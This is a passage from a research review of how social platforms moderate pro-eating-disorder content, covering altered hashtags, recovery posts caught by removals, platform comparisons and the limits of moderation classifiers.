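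The evidence on reactions weakened the following year. Stewart and colleagues modelled a post's likes by comparing each member's posts with that member's other posts, so that popular members could not distort the result. They also controlled for the number of hashtags, since posts with more hashtags are easier to find, and for the root the tags came from. After these adjustments, using a variant no longer predicted more likes. A greater edit distance still did, but the coefficient was only 0.013 on the logarithm of likes, which suggests a difference of a few per cent at most between the plainest and most altered spellings. Neither measure predicted the number of comments. Stewart and colleagues present the edit-distance result as extending the 2016 finding, but most of the original 15 to 30% gap seems to have come from who was posting and how they tagged.

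Chancellor and colleagues also found that posts with variants carried more tags about self-harm, isolation and suicide. This is a serious finding if moderation pushed people towards more dangerous company. But at least part of the link may exist because one widely used "variant" was a self-harm tag to begin with. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, mentions other research that identified one of the altered "secretsociety" tags as a deliberately ambiguous label for self-harm, and Stewart and colleagues list the same tag as the most common variant at distance 3. The people posting it may have been in great distress, but we could learn little from that about what happens when someone misspells "anorexia".

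The restrictions seem to have reduced the use of the words they targeted, though variants replaced an unknown share of that use. The press release overstated its claim, but calling the policy a success would be just as wrong, because members found replacements so easily. The researchers' practical suggestions don't depend on the disputed claim. They proposed letting people search for the tags but putting links to help organizations on the results page, and having the search box suggest recovery-related terms instead of similar pro-ED ones.

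### When is an altered tag an evasion?

Both studies treat the variants as a response to moderation. The best evidence for this comes from a comparison with Twitter, which had not restricted pro-ED hashtags. Stewart and colleagues examined 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained a root tag or a variant. Only 15.0% had a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. After April 2012, the share with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram, while the change on Twitter was not statistically significant. Just 23 tweets had a deep variant, meaning one that differed from its root by more than one character. Those tweets averaged about 70 characters, half of Twitter's limit at the time, so lack of space doesn't explain why people kept to simpler spellings.

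(Stewart and colleagues also state that 51% of the Instagram posts contained a variant and no root tag. If both figures were right, only about 1% of posts would have had a variant and a root together, which seems unlikely when people often put many hashtags on one post. The 51% is probably a slip for the 51.9% that contained any variant.)

A later study of Twitter, *Examining the Pro-Eating Disorders Community on Twitter Via the Hashtag #proana*, fits the same pattern. The most prominent tag used alongside "proana" was the correctly spelled "thinspo". The comparison between platforms is imperfect because they attracted somewhat different people, and because Instagram users tend to add long strings of hashtags, which gives every post more chances to include a variant. But these differences would not explain why the share rose on Instagram after the restrictions and stayed roughly level on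 Twitter, so the restrictions probably caused the rise.

However, the share of Instagram posts containing a "variant" rose by only 13.1 points, and the overall share was 51.9%. If the averages before and after the restrictions were close to the overall share, close to 40% of posts already contained a variant before there was any restriction to evade.

Some of the most common variants may not be deliberate disguises. Edit distance measures how far apart two spellings are, so a plural can be as far from its root as a deliberate misspelling. "Bulimic" is an ordinary adjective one letter different from "bulimia", and "eatingdisorders" is a plural. Both are among the three most common variants at distance 1, and about four in five of the posts with any variant had one from that group. Other variants are words from other languages, or close to them. "Anoreksya", the example that Stewart and colleagues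 use to explain edit distance, is one letter away from the normal Polish word for anorexia. People also stretch words for emphasis, so even "thinspooo" might show enthusiasm rather than an attempt at disguise.

Labeling a variant as evasion is therefore an inference about intent, which is what researchers want to use the variants to detect. It would be safer to say that restrictions increased the use of some variants, and that nobody can tell from a single post whether its author was avoiding a filter, writing in Polish or making a typo.

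Even a deliberate misspelling is poor evidence that a post's author is pro-ED. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024) collected 14,816 TikTok posts from 2016 to 2023 about body image, dieting and eating disorders. Among the 612 most common hashtags, they identified ten "moderation evaders", including misspellings and abbreviations. When they grouped the hashtags by which ones appeared together, all ten fell into the group about recovery.

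People posting pro-eating-disorder content might add recovery tags as cover, and the researchers worried that people searching for recovery would come across harmful videos. So they also reviewed the videos by hand. Under the five most common evasive tags, they often found recovery content, including advice on getting better and accounts of the harm eating disorders cause. Many videos under one of the other tags, however, glorified eating disorders. Optimism was the most common emotion in the descriptions of videos with evasive tags, although sadness and fear were more frequent than under ordinary tags. The AI-written summaries of videos under similar tags in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* (2024) also mostly describe recovery.

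Bickham and colleagues found that TikTok had blocked searches for the ordinary eating-disorder recovery tag. People in recovery may therefore have misspelled the tag for the same reason as other users, to get around the block and find one another. One of the ten evasive terms was the Polish word for anorexia, which TikTok had also blocked.

Pro-anorexia and pro-recovery users on Flickr also used many of the same tags. Yom-Tov and colleagues found that users' favourite photographs were more revealing, at least for pro-anorexia users, who were 8.4 times more likely to pick pro-anorexia photographs. Pro-recovery users picked from both groups equally.

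### New members, or old members with new accounts?

Stewart and colleagues wanted to know whether the community's established members or its newcomers were the first to use new spellings. They measured each account's age from its first pro-ED post in the data and called the account a newcomer for its first ten weeks. They called an account committed if at least ten weeks passed between its first and last pro-ED posts.

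The community used more variants each year, but individual members used fewer the longer they stayed. The estimated odds of a variant rose by about 32% with each calendar year and fell by about 21% with each year of a member's own time in the community. Overall use still rose because new people kept arriving, and they started with more variants than earlier arrivals were then using. Newcomers also chose spellings further from the root, both one week and ten weeks after the ban.

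Newcomers who stayed were 5.09% more likely to use a variant than newcomers who soon left. This difference is small, and membership generally explains very little about who uses a variant, so a moderator could infer almost nothing from an altered tag about how long its author had been in the community. Adding an account's age and the date to the model improved its fit by less than 0.4%. The improvement was about 8.5% for distance-4 variants, but the date had by far the strongest effect there.

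The Instagram members started with the newest spellings but later went back to the standard ones. In an earlier study of beer-drinking forums, new members also adopted the latest expressions, but they kept using them even as the forum's language changed.

Stewart and colleagues offer three explanations without choosing between them. New members may use extreme spellings to prove that they belong. They may be "flag-planting" (trying to claim a tag of their own). Or some may be returning members who opened new accounts and became more careful after Instagram removed their old ones.

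If the apparent newcomers were returning members with new accounts, the whole result would mean something different. Stewart and colleagues could follow only accounts, so someone with three years in the community and a week-old account would count as a newcomer. There is some reason to think this happened. Gerrard found users on Instagram and Tumblr who announced that they had a back-up account in case they lost their main one, or that a platform had already removed an earlier account. Gerrard doesn't say how many did so, and looked at accounts a few years after the period Stewart and colleagues studied.

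If the "newcomers" were returning members, that would also explain how they knew the most elaborate spellings from the start, which real beginners would have to learn. It is less clear why returning members would later go back to standard spellings. Someone who had lost one account would have good reason to stay careful with the next, although caution can fade when moderators leave the new account alone.

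Another explanation, which Stewart and colleagues don't discuss, seems at least as good as any of theirs. The restrictions affected search, and new accounts depend on search the most. A new member with no followers needs a tag that strangers can look up, which a restricted tag doesn't provide. Once the account has an audience, its posts reach people anyway, so the owner can go back to normal spelling and lose little. This explains both the early variants and their later decline, and it applies equally to beginners and to people who have lost an account and need to find their friends again.

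Better data could help separate these explanations. If returning members were responsible, the new accounts should quickly connect with the followers of accounts that had just disappeared. If members used the variants because they needed to be found, they should drop them as their follower numbers rise, whatever the age of the account. Stewart and colleagues could run neither test because Instagram did not provide join dates and they had no data on who was connected to whom.

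If the newcomers were mostly beginners, the community was teaching recruits its vocabulary very quickly. If they were mostly returning members, removing accounts was helping to change the language, because it repeatedly made experienced people open new accounts and gave them a reason to avoid detection.

### From spelling to pictures and sound

A search pattern based on "anorexia" can find only words that look like "anorexia". The 672 variants would not include unrelated words that members switched to, and the search would miss posts from members who stopped using hashtags. Gerrard looked for the posts that this kind of study misses.

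On Instagram, Gerrard searched account names and profile descriptions for pro-ED terms and found 96 accounts related to eating disorders, of which 74 were public. Only 561 (about 35%) of 1,612 posts from the public accounts had hashtags. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed topics related to eating disorders and, from the blogs the site recommended, chose 50 that seemed pro-ED. Of 1,000 posts from those blogs, 218 had hashtags. A study that collected posts by hashtag would have missed 70% of the posts across both platforms.

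Gerrard concludes that users avoid hashtags because they know that platforms watch them. This is plausible, but the numbers come from a single point in time, so we can't tell whether tagging had declined. The accounts also either announced themselves in their profiles or were already promoted by Tumblr, so their owners may have had less need of hashtags. As with the altered spellings, it is hard to tell whether users were hiding from moderators or already had an audience.

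Without tags, members recognized one another by other signs. Some were in their profiles, including abbreviations that fitness and nutrition accounts also use. Their photographs were often in black and white or bleached-out colours and emphasized bones, but also resembled fashion photography. Gerrard needed a long time to learn which signs belonged to the community, while a human moderator may have only a few seconds for each post. Even so, Gerrard acknowledges that some of the interpretations may have been wrong.

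Profiles also carried disclaimers, most commonly some form of "not pro-anything". Gerrard reads them mainly as messages to moderators, meant to make an account look harmless. Another researcher whom Gerrard discusses sees them as attempts to escape a stigmatized label. The disclaimers could also be true, since people with eating disorders often have mixed feelings about their illness. They are difficult for a classifier to interpret because they plainly deny pro-ED intent but were common on accounts that Gerrard had classed as pro-ED.

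Gerrard hardly needed to search after the first few steps, because the platforms' recommendation systems supplied more pro-eating-disorder content. When Gerrard followed bulimia as a topic, Tumblr displayed a message that "all the best things about bulimia" would now show up automatically. The message appeared directly under a notice offering emotional support. Search restrictions therefore help curious people who have not yet joined in the most, and do little for those whose feeds already contain the material.

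Written tags matter even less on video platforms. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of research, found that many forms of harmful content had moved to TikTok from Instagram and Facebook. A video's tag may also not match its images. *Blurring the Boundaries* cites an analysis of 150 TikTok posts with a recovery tag, in which "transformation" videos often began in the style of thinspiration before turning to recovery, so a viewer who stopped halfway through might see only the thinspiration.

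Platforms have nevertheless continued to block tags. TikTok blocked "SkinnyTok" in 2025 after pressure from European regulators, according to The Star's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok after European regulators raise concerns* (2025). In Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025), Brooke Erin Duffy, who studies social media at Cornell University, predicted that users would get around any such measure. She also said that content in "gray zones" would be much harder to regulate. Videos in which people show what they eat in a day are an example, since the same title can be used for a balanced diet or a dangerously small one.

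A year later, Kurier's *SkinnyTok* (2026) reported that the trend was still spreading on social media, though this was the newspaper's impression and not a measurement. The article's main news was that Instagram had put a warning about an extremely thin body type on an influencer's photograph. Because the platform was responding to a picture, the influencer could not have avoided the warning by changing the spelling of a word.

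Images can be ambiguous, and they are harder to judge when combined with words and sound. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video that shows an empty bowl. The on-screen text is just "breakfast", a slow song mentions wanting a perfect body, and the only hashtag is an everyday term that has a second meaning in the community. Each part is harmless on its own, but someone who knows the community's code would understand the combination as glorifying not eating.

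The everyday hashtag in that example disguises content better than a misspelling does. A platform can block a made-up word without affecting many people, but if it blocks an ordinary word, nearly everyone affected will be innocent. The share of harm-seeking users, *p*, is very low for the word alone, and only the rest of the video raises it. Shaveet and colleagues argue that communities adopt such words because platforms can't ban them. They also describe how references change with popular culture. For example, images of Korean pop stars were less often associated with pro-ED content before the early 2020s.

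The researchers propose collecting and labelling pro-ED videos continuously, and revising the criteria for inclusion as the references change. People who know the current codes would contribute videos from their own feeds and explain what the videos meant to insiders. These contributors might be people in recovery who keep being shown such content against their wishes. Clinicians would then judge whether that meaning promoted eating-disorder behaviours. Both groups are needed because a clinician may miss the reference, and an insider may not be able to tell whether it is clinically dangerous. Ordinary academic research is too slow for this purpose, since the researchers estimate that a study of pro-ED content can take more than one or two years to reach publication.

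The plan has a prototype, but Shaveet and colleagues haven't yet tested whether it improves detection. Their existing collection of labelled TikTok videos covers a single year. The plan also depends on people continuing to look at this material closely enough to explain it, even though they may be trying to get away from it. Even in a perfectly up-to-date collection, the labels would record what a video means to the community, which may differ from what its maker meant. A video whose maker copied a popular format without knowing the code, as newcomers to a coded term often do, would get the same label as one whose maker knew it.

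## The costs of weak and strict moderation

Pro-eating-disorder posts and recovery posts can look alike even to researchers who study them for months, so a platform will make mistakes whatever it does. A lenient platform leaves up posts that encourage people to stay ill, while a strict one also removes posts by people who are trying to get better. Researchers have studied the effects of lenient moderation by collecting millions of posts that were still online, and the effects of strict moderation by interviewing people whose posts had been removed.

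### Three platforms compared

Kristina Lerman and colleagues compared Twitter, TikTok and Reddit in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* (2025). Twitter's rules prohibited posts that glorified self-harm, but enforcement was lax, and in March 2023 a search for a pro-anorexia term still returned posts promoting food restriction. TikTok blocked a similar search and showed mental health resources instead. Reddit leaves most decisions to the volunteers who run its forums, although the company banned several pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018.

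| | Twitter | TikTok | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users | 14,816 videos from 6,612 users | 178,272 posts and 218,139 comments from 46 forums |
| Period | October 2022 to March 2023 | December 2016 to April 2023 | January 2019 to November 2023 |
| How researchers found it | Search terms | The same search terms | Choice of relevant forums |
| Networks | Users who retweeted each other; hashtags used together | Hashtags used together | Forums that mentioned one another |

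For Twitter, the researchers drew a network in which each point was a user and a line joined two users who had retweeted each other. They then ran an algorithm that looks for groups with many more lines inside them than chance would produce, and it found 402. To learn what the large groups talked about, the researchers gave GPT-4, a language model, 200 random posts from each and asked for a one-sentence summary.

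Four of the ten largest groups promoted eating disorders. Together they had about 85,000 members, or 15% of all users, but wrote roughly 40% of the tweets. The four groups often retweeted one another and seldom retweeted anyone else, so Lerman and colleagues call them an echo chamber. Another group, of about 22,000 users, sat between them and the rest of the network and mostly criticized the pro-anorexia groups as toxic and harmful.

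Hashtags followed a similar pattern. On TikTok, recovery tags often appeared with tags about body positivity. On Twitter, openly pro-anorexia tags such as "thinspo" and "proana" appeared together and alongside tags that glorified self-harm and suicide.

The researchers also used software that scores each post for emotions such as sadness, fear, joy and love. In the eating-disorder groups on Twitter, original posts were more negative than posts elsewhere, while the replies were warmer. Reddit's eating-disorder and mental health forums showed the same pattern. Lerman and colleagues take this to mean that people vent and receive support. That seems right, but a loving reply may encourage someone to eat or congratulate her on not eating, and the software would score both as loving. The scores therefore help explain why people stay in these groups but don't show whether staying is good for them.

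The toxicity scores are even easier to misread. Harmful eating-disorder content is hard to define, so the researchers measured toxic language with a model that detects insults, threats and obscenity. The model often flagged users who criticized the pro-anorexia groups, because they swore, although Lerman and colleagues consider those posts a minimal risk. People venting about their own distress swear too. A politely worded tip for dangerous weight loss would presumably score low, so a platform that removed posts by this score could delete the criticism and leave the tips up. The better evidence against Twitter is what the four groups talked about and whom they retweeted.

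### Why the comparison doesn't isolate moderation

Lerman and colleagues conclude that weak moderation lets groups like these flourish and that effective moderation disrupts them. They may well be right, but the three platforms differ in many ways besides their rules, and the three samples also differ in many ways.

One of the search terms was the name that Twitter's eating-disorder community uses for itself, so the search was bound to find many of its members. The network also left out retweets of posts that contained none of the search terms. A member who mostly retweeted music news would therefore seem to care only about weight. The Reddit data begin just after the 2018 bans, so the researchers have no posts from the forums that Reddit closed and can't compare the site before and after the bans.

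The networks aren't comparable either. Each point in the Twitter network was a person, but each point in the Reddit network was a forum, and a line meant that somebody in one forum had mentioned another. A Reddit forum could therefore look well connected even if its members talked only to each other, as long as a few of them occasionally mentioned a bodybuilding forum.

The researchers also judge connections somewhat inconsistently. On Twitter, eating-disorder hashtags were linked to popular tags about diet and weight loss, and the researchers worry that dieters will come across harmful posts. Eating-disorder forums on Reddit were linked to weight-loss forums, but they count this in Reddit's favour. Either judgment could be right, depending on who follows the links and what they find, which a count of mentions doesn't show.

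Twitter may also have always attracted different people. Branley and Covey found that pro-anorexia posts were more common there than on Tumblr in 2014, which could reflect lax moderation at the time or a lasting difference between the two sites' users. Yom-Tov and colleagues also saw pro-anorexia users keeping to themselves on Flickr in 2012, so isolation isn't unique to Twitter.

Lerman and colleagues borrow a theory of radicalization to explain how the groups hold on to people. According to the theory, someone who feels worthless finds a group that offers a goal and praises progress towards it, and gradually loses touch with anyone who thinks differently. Testing this would mean following people as they join, stay and leave, but the researchers have about six months of tweets. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish people with eating disorders from people who just discuss them, and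 that they have no evidence that joining makes anyone ill or makes an existing illness worse.

What people post can also differ greatly from what they see, especially on a platform that chooses videos for them. In Beat's 2022 survey, 83% of respondents picked Instagram as one of the platforms that could be most harmful to people with eating disorders, and 75% picked TikTok. YouTube came third with 34%. Respondents mentioned TikTok 81 times in their answers and Twitter only 27 times. These answers partly reflect which platforms people use, so they don't show that Twitter is safer than TikTok. But they suggest that a platform can block pro-ED searches and still distress many people with eating disorders.

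*Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026), a more recent survey by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), fits the favourable account of Reddit. NEDA collected 2,670 responses in April 2026, most of them from people with an eating disorder. Those who mainly used Reddit reported less harm on most measures, which NEDA credits to the site's text format, topic-based forums and volunteer moderators. Age may also matter, because teenagers reported more harm than adults on almost every question, and 70% of those who mainly used TikTok were teenagers. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for users in general. Only 2% of teenagers and 9% of adults said they reported harmful posts, which is a concern for any platform that waits for user reports, as Twitter largely did.

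Large pro-anorexia groups operated openly on Twitter in 2022 and 2023. Lax enforcement probably contributed, but how much is unknown. A better test would follow one platform through a rule change and compare it with another whose rules stayed the same, much as Stewart and colleagues compared hashtag spellings on Instagram and Twitter.

### What people lose when their posts disappear

A collection like Lerman's leaves out posts that the platform has deleted, so the people who wrote those posts are the main source on the harm removal causes. Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020), in *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, drew on two years of observing people with eating disorders online. They read thousands of Instagram posts and threads on Reddit and Tumblr, and interviewed 20 adults who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities. Some of the interviewees were in recovery,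 some were relapsing, and some had grown used to living with their illness.

One interviewee, whom the researchers call Grace, posted on Instagram about regaining weight. Instagram removed a selfie because she looked too thin, and she felt sad, ashamed and "unworthy to be seen". Another, Dani, kept a Tumblr blog about her eating disorder and body image. She avoided giving other users tips, partly to escape moderation, but Tumblr closed the blog anyway and never told her which post had broken the rules.

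People who weren't told why they were banned came up with their own explanations. Shortly before Dani was banned, an anonymous user had asked her to delete a post without saying which one, so she assumed this person had reported her. When Instagram banned a private account of hers, she blamed her followers. She may have been wrong both times, since an automated system could have been responsible.

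Marie, another interviewee, felt that she was being punished when she had done nothing wrong. After losing a MyFitnessPal account she had used for nearly ten years, she received the number of NEDA's helpline. She found this insulting and took it to mean that she should go away and stop having an eating disorder. A helpline can be useful to someone who wants to recover, but Marie hadn't asked for one.

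The most obvious loss was the posts themselves, because most interviewees kept no copies. Some had used their posts as a diary. Andrea had often written down her intrusive thoughts in posts that look alarming on their own. When she began to recover, she reread them and could see that she was getting better, because she now had far fewer such thoughts.

People also lost contact with one another. After the Tumblr ban, Dani had nobody to talk to and felt depressed. When Reddit closed the forum r/ProED in November 2018, its members lost advice on getting through bad days, such as what to do when they felt unable to eat. One former member wrote that they had really tried to recover and now wanted to purge. This was one person's reaction soon after the ban, and we can't tell from the study how many members got worse or whether any got better.

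Those who stayed online often said less. Dani mostly stopped posting and only read. Andrea decided not to share a post on a new support forum because she thought it contained specific numbers or a complaint about not being small enough. Sasha opened a second Instagram account with milder content, and Christy stopped posting thinspiration and saved it privately instead.

Feuston and colleagues regard this self-censorship as a further harm and compare it to hiding an illness from family and friends. The comparison is persuasive in Dani's case. But the rules were meant to produce changes like Christy's, since other people no longer saw the thinspiration, and Andrea's post could have upset someone else on the forum. The interviews are good evidence of harm to the people who fell silent, but measuring any benefit to their readers would take a different study.

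Appeals seldom helped. Grace was the only interviewee who got an Instagram account back, and Instagram made her delete every post that broke its rules and stop posting as she had before. Opening a new account was easier. Sasha did so "instantly", though she then had to find her followers. Bans may therefore be harder on people who value their old posts and friendships than on people who only want to spread thinspiration, but the study didn't compare the two groups.

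The researchers recruited only people who had experienced removal, 12 of them through the classified-ads site Craigslist. They set out to present these people's perspective and did not judge each removal against the platform's rules, so the number of mistaken removals is unknown. Someone can lose her diary and her friends even when the rules required the removal.

Some communities reduced the risk to readers without removing posts. Rose, who was in recovery, could use one of Twitter's eating-disorder communities because members put content warnings above their posts, which let her scroll past. She was there a few years before Lerman and colleagues collected their tweets, and may have been in a different part of the site. Still, her experience shows that even a loosely moderated platform can contain places where someone in recovery feels safe.

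### When recovery posts do harm

Leaving recovery posts alone can harm some users. One respondent to Beat's survey had been doing well for some time and had deliberately followed no eating-disorder content on TikTok. Their feed still filled with recovery-tagged videos, many of which mentioned dangerous behaviours, and they found the videos triggering. But others told Beat that recovery accounts had motivated or comforted them.

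To find out how common such material was, Scott Griffiths and colleagues collected 250 TikTok posts under ten recovery hashtags in June 2025 for *Blurring the Boundaries*. Recovery-oriented themes appeared in 58.4% of the posts and themes that reinforced eating disorders in 50.0%, so at least 8% must have contained both.

Some judgments behind these figures are debatable. The researchers classified a post comparing the feeling of starvation to a drug addict's euphoria as romanticizing starvation, though another reader might take the comparison as a warning. But they also found posts that tracked food and bodies in numbers, and a recovery hashtag doesn't make those posts safe for someone trying to stop counting.

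*Visions of recovery* (Greene, Norling and colleagues, 2023) examined 241 popular TikTok videos with recovery tags for five diagnoses. "Diet culture", which roughly means treating thinness as both health and virtue, came up in 44.4% of them. Griffiths and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of trouble in recovery content, but it includes videos that criticized diet culture. Criticism appeared in 25.7% of the sample and promotion in 11.6%. If TikTok had removed every video that criticized or promoted diet culture, it would have lost about two critical videos for each one that promoted it.

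Of the 28 videos that promoted diet culture, 20 had the tag for binge-eating recovery and only three had the anorexia tag. Creators using the binge-eating recovery tag often presented weight loss as recovery. A platform that designed its rules around anorexia could therefore miss most of this material, and might mistake it for ordinary health advice.

A harmless recovery video can also appear beside harmful ones. Griffiths and colleagues obtained a month of TikTok data from 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders, three quarters of whom had anorexia. TikTok delivered each person an average of 139 videos with recovery tags and 39 with pro-ED tags. About a quarter of the videos identified had both kinds of tag, and the researchers left these out of the main analysis.

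People who received more recovery videos also received more pro-ED videos. Across the 42 participants, the correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both counts ranked people in the same order. It was still 0.81 after the researchers allowed for the total number of videos each person received. An interest in eating disorders could attract both kinds of video, so the correlation doesn't show that watching recovery videos brings pro-ED videos into a feed. The researchers found no link between either kind of video and the severity of people's symptoms, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a small or moderate one.

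An account that looks pro-anorexia this year may be a recovery account a few years later. In *Recovery amid pro-anorexia* (2016), Chancellor, Mitra and De Choudhury analysed 68 million posts from about 10,000 Tumblr users and estimated that half would show signs of recovery after four years. These signs came from what people posted and may not match what a doctor would find. If a platform closes a recovery account because of the old pro-anorexia posts still on it, it also removes the recovery posts.

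### How often is a removal a mistake?

The interviews show that platforms sometimes remove recovery posts, but none of Feuston and colleagues, Lerman and colleagues, Beat or NEDA gives a rate of wrongful removal. Lerman and colleagues cite TikTok figures in which reported violations rose from 0.087% in 2023 to 3.669% in early 2024. They don't explain what these are percentages of, and the rise could come from broader rules or stricter enforcement as easily as from worse videos. The figures also don't measure how many moderation decisions were right.

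Greene and colleagues selected 250 TikTok videos, and nine of them (3.6%) disappeared before the analysis was finished. This is the closest available figure to a rate of wrongful removal, but the study was not designed to measure one. Some creators may have deleted their videos or made them private, and TikTok may have had good reason to remove others. The sample also left out any video that TikTok had removed before the researchers collected their data.

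A proper estimate would have to separate the share of recovery posts that are wrongly removed from the share of removals that are mistakes. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 recovery posts and 1,000 pro-ED posts, and removes 200 of the recovery posts and 600 of the pro-ED posts. It has wrongly removed 2% of the recovery posts, but 25% of its removals are mistakes. The company could accurately quote the first figure while its critics accurately quote the second.

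To measure either one, a platform would need to keep a random sample of removed posts and have people who know these communities judge them in the context of the rest of each account. It would also need to estimate how many recovery posts stayed up. Successful appeals are a poor substitute because Dani's appeal went unanswered, Grace got her account back only on terms that treated her posts as violations, and someone who feels ashamed may never appeal.

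The written rules now make finer distinctions than these stories might suggest. Since May 2024, TikTok has banned the promotion of disordered eating and dangerous weight loss, and restricted such material in the feeds of users under 18. Meta makes an exception for recovery images, so a selfie like Grace's should probably stay on Instagram if the reviewer or the software can tell that she is recovering.

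### Different errors, and a real disagreement

Most of these studies could detect only one kind of error. Lerman and colleagues could find pro-ED posts that Twitter had missed, but not recovery posts that TikTok or Reddit had removed. Feuston and colleagues spoke to people whose posts had been removed, but could not count the harmful posts that stayed up. A single platform can make both errors. Bickham and colleagues found that TikTok had blocked searches for an ordinary recovery tag. Griffiths and colleagues collected recovery-tagged posts from TikTok two years after Bickham and colleagues' data end, and half of them contained something that reinforced eating disorders.

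The studies conflict on one point, which is whether moderation weakens emotional support. Lerman and colleagues suggest that effective moderation can prevent harmful content without doing so, because Reddit's remaining forums still show distressed posts and warm replies. But those data omit people who left after losing a forum, some of whom Feuston and colleagues heard from. Support can evidently continue under strict rules, though not for everyone who had it before.

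The clearest case is r/ProED. Lerman and colleagues cite its closure as an example of Reddit acting against pro-ED forums, while Feuston and colleagues call it a support community and a form of activism. Marie told them that "pro-ED" meant a place to vent and find support for someone who didn't want help yet. But the researchers also report that, in pro-ED communities generally, thinspiration can appear alongside attempts to recover. Both descriptions of the forum could therefore be accurate, and the disagreement is about whether the support was worth the exposure to thinspiration. Neither study measured members' health before and after the closure, which would be necessary to settle the question.

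The closure may have affected the platform comparison. Feuston and colleagues saw former members of the banned forums join other sites. They don't say how many went to Twitter, but if many did, the closure would have made Reddit look better and Twitter look worse even if no one had recovered.

NEDA argues that platforms should recommend harmful content less often instead of removing everything about eating disorders. One of its respondents said that social media had kept them alive, and wished people would stop trying to silence those who are struggling. If Tumblr had only stopped recommending Dani's blog, she would have kept her posts and the few people who wrote back to her.

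Reducing a forum's visibility also has drawbacks, as Reddit's "quarantine" shows. Visitors to a quarantined forum first see a warning, and the forum no longer appears in search results or the site's popular feeds. Morgan, who ran a quarantined forum, told Feuston and colleagues that hundreds of people had been subscribing every few weeks. After the quarantine, new subscriptions slowed to a halt, and she said people were reluctant to talk because they felt watched. This was a serious loss if the forum was helping people, but the quarantine worked as intended if the forum was making them worse.

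Platforms also have to decide whether to loosen or tighten the rules for posts with a recovery label. Meta loosens them for some images, giving weight to what the poster meant. Griffiths and colleagues focus on the viewers, pointing out that people who look at recovery tags are likely to be vulnerable, so calorie counts and body comparisons may be more dangerous there than elsewhere.

A platform could act on both concerns by leaving a post like Grace's on her page but not recommending it to strangers. She would keep her picture and the followers who knew her story, but would probably miss some encouragement from strangers.

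## How classifiers handle coded terms and recovery posts

The old hashtag "thyghgapp" shows how the main kinds of moderation software differ. Instagram users adopted it and other misspellings after the platform restricted "thighgap", a term for the space that some thin people have between their upper legs when they stand.

Two posts might use this tag. The first is a photograph of very thin legs, with a caption urging followers to keep losing weight. In the second, a woman in recovery describes the years she spent chasing a thigh gap and says she is glad she stopped. She uses the old spelling because people who are still ill might search for it. A good system would flag the first post but not the second.

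### A list of banned words

The simplest system compares each tag with a list. If a harmful post and a recovery post both use the tag "thyghgapp", but the list contains only "thighgap", the system flags neither. Once a moderator adds "thyghgapp", the system flags both, because a list of tags cannot distinguish between posts with the same tag.

Looser matching makes a list harder to get around. "Thyghgapp" is two edits away from "thighgap", so a filter that accepted anything within two edits would catch it before any moderator had seen it. This works fairly well for long, unusual words. But "ana" is only one edit away from "an", "and" and "any", so the same tolerance would flag nearly every English sentence. Looser matching also doesn't help with everyday words that have a second meaning.

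### A classifier trained on labelled posts

A classifier learns from thousands of labelled posts how strongly each word, tag or visual feature is associated with each label. When one tag is unfamiliar, it can therefore use the rest of the post to choose a label.

*Potential benefits and limitations of machine learning* (Fardouly, Crosby and Sukunesan, 2022) describes an early study, *This Post Will Just Get Taken Down* (Chancellor, Lin and De Choudhury, 2016), which used the tags and captions of 62,000 Instagram posts to predict which ones the platform had removed. The predictions were right 69% of the time.

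*Multimodal Classification of Moderated Online Pro-Eating Disorder Content* (Chancellor, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2017) describes a stronger system for Tumblr, which banned posts that encouraged eating disorders. The researchers collected about 877,000 photo posts with 31 pro-eating-disorder tags. Three of them developed a scale that rated posts as acceptable, acceptable but difficult to judge, or a likely violation. The classifier learned from several thousand of these ratings, using each post's tags and picture. The final test mixed 569 posts that Tumblr's moderators had removed with 4,090 acceptable ones, mostly ordinary posts on subjects such as fashion and fitness.

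The classifier caught 85% of the removed posts, and 52% of its flags were correct, which means about 480 correct flags and 450 false ones. Fardouly and colleagues contrast its 89% accuracy with the 69% for Instagram. But a program that never flagged anything would have scored 88% on the Tumblr test, because 88% of the posts were acceptable. Accuracy is not very informative when one class is so much larger than the other. Many researchers prefer F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful posts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The Tumblr classifier's F1 was 0.65. Versions of a simpler classifier that used only the tags or only the picture scored no higher than 0.45.

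Two of the classifier's mistakes show what it had learned. It gave a 99% probability that moderators would remove a black-and-white photograph of a slim person's midriff, but the person looked healthy and the post stayed up. Violations in the data often had that pose and lacked colour. It gave only a 29% probability for a colour photograph of someone whose face was visible, but moderators removed it. Text on the photograph encouraged starvation, and the classifier couldn't read text in images.

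The classifier would also have ignored a new spelling, because it used only the 40,000 most common tags in its training data. When "thyghgapp" was new, the classifier would have classified our harmful post by the picture and any other tags. A photograph of thin legs might have been enough for it to flag the post, but it would have missed a post whose only warning sign was the new tag.

We can't tell how the classifier would have treated the recovery post, because the researchers dropped every post with a recovery tag from their main collection. They reasoned that such tags promote healthy behaviour and seldom appear on posts that break the rules, but the mixed TikTok posts in *Blurring the Boundaries* cast doubt on that assumption. Dropping these posts also removed many of the hardest cases from both training and testing, so we can learn little about recovery posts from the 450 false flags.

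### Learning a platform's mistakes

Past removals are a convenient but imperfect source of labels. Platforms already have them, but a removal shows only that a moderator or a program decided against a post, and a post may stay up because nobody looked at it.

Suppose 1,000 posts contain "thyghgapp", of which 400 are harmful and 600 are not. Moderators have removed 100 of the harmful posts and 60 of the others, mostly recovery posts with pictures of thin people. A classifier that copied these decisions exactly would score 100% when its developers tested it on more of the same moderators' decisions. But it would miss three quarters of the harmful posts, and 60 of its 160 flags would be wrong. If the platform then trained the next version on the new removals, that version would learn the same mistakes.

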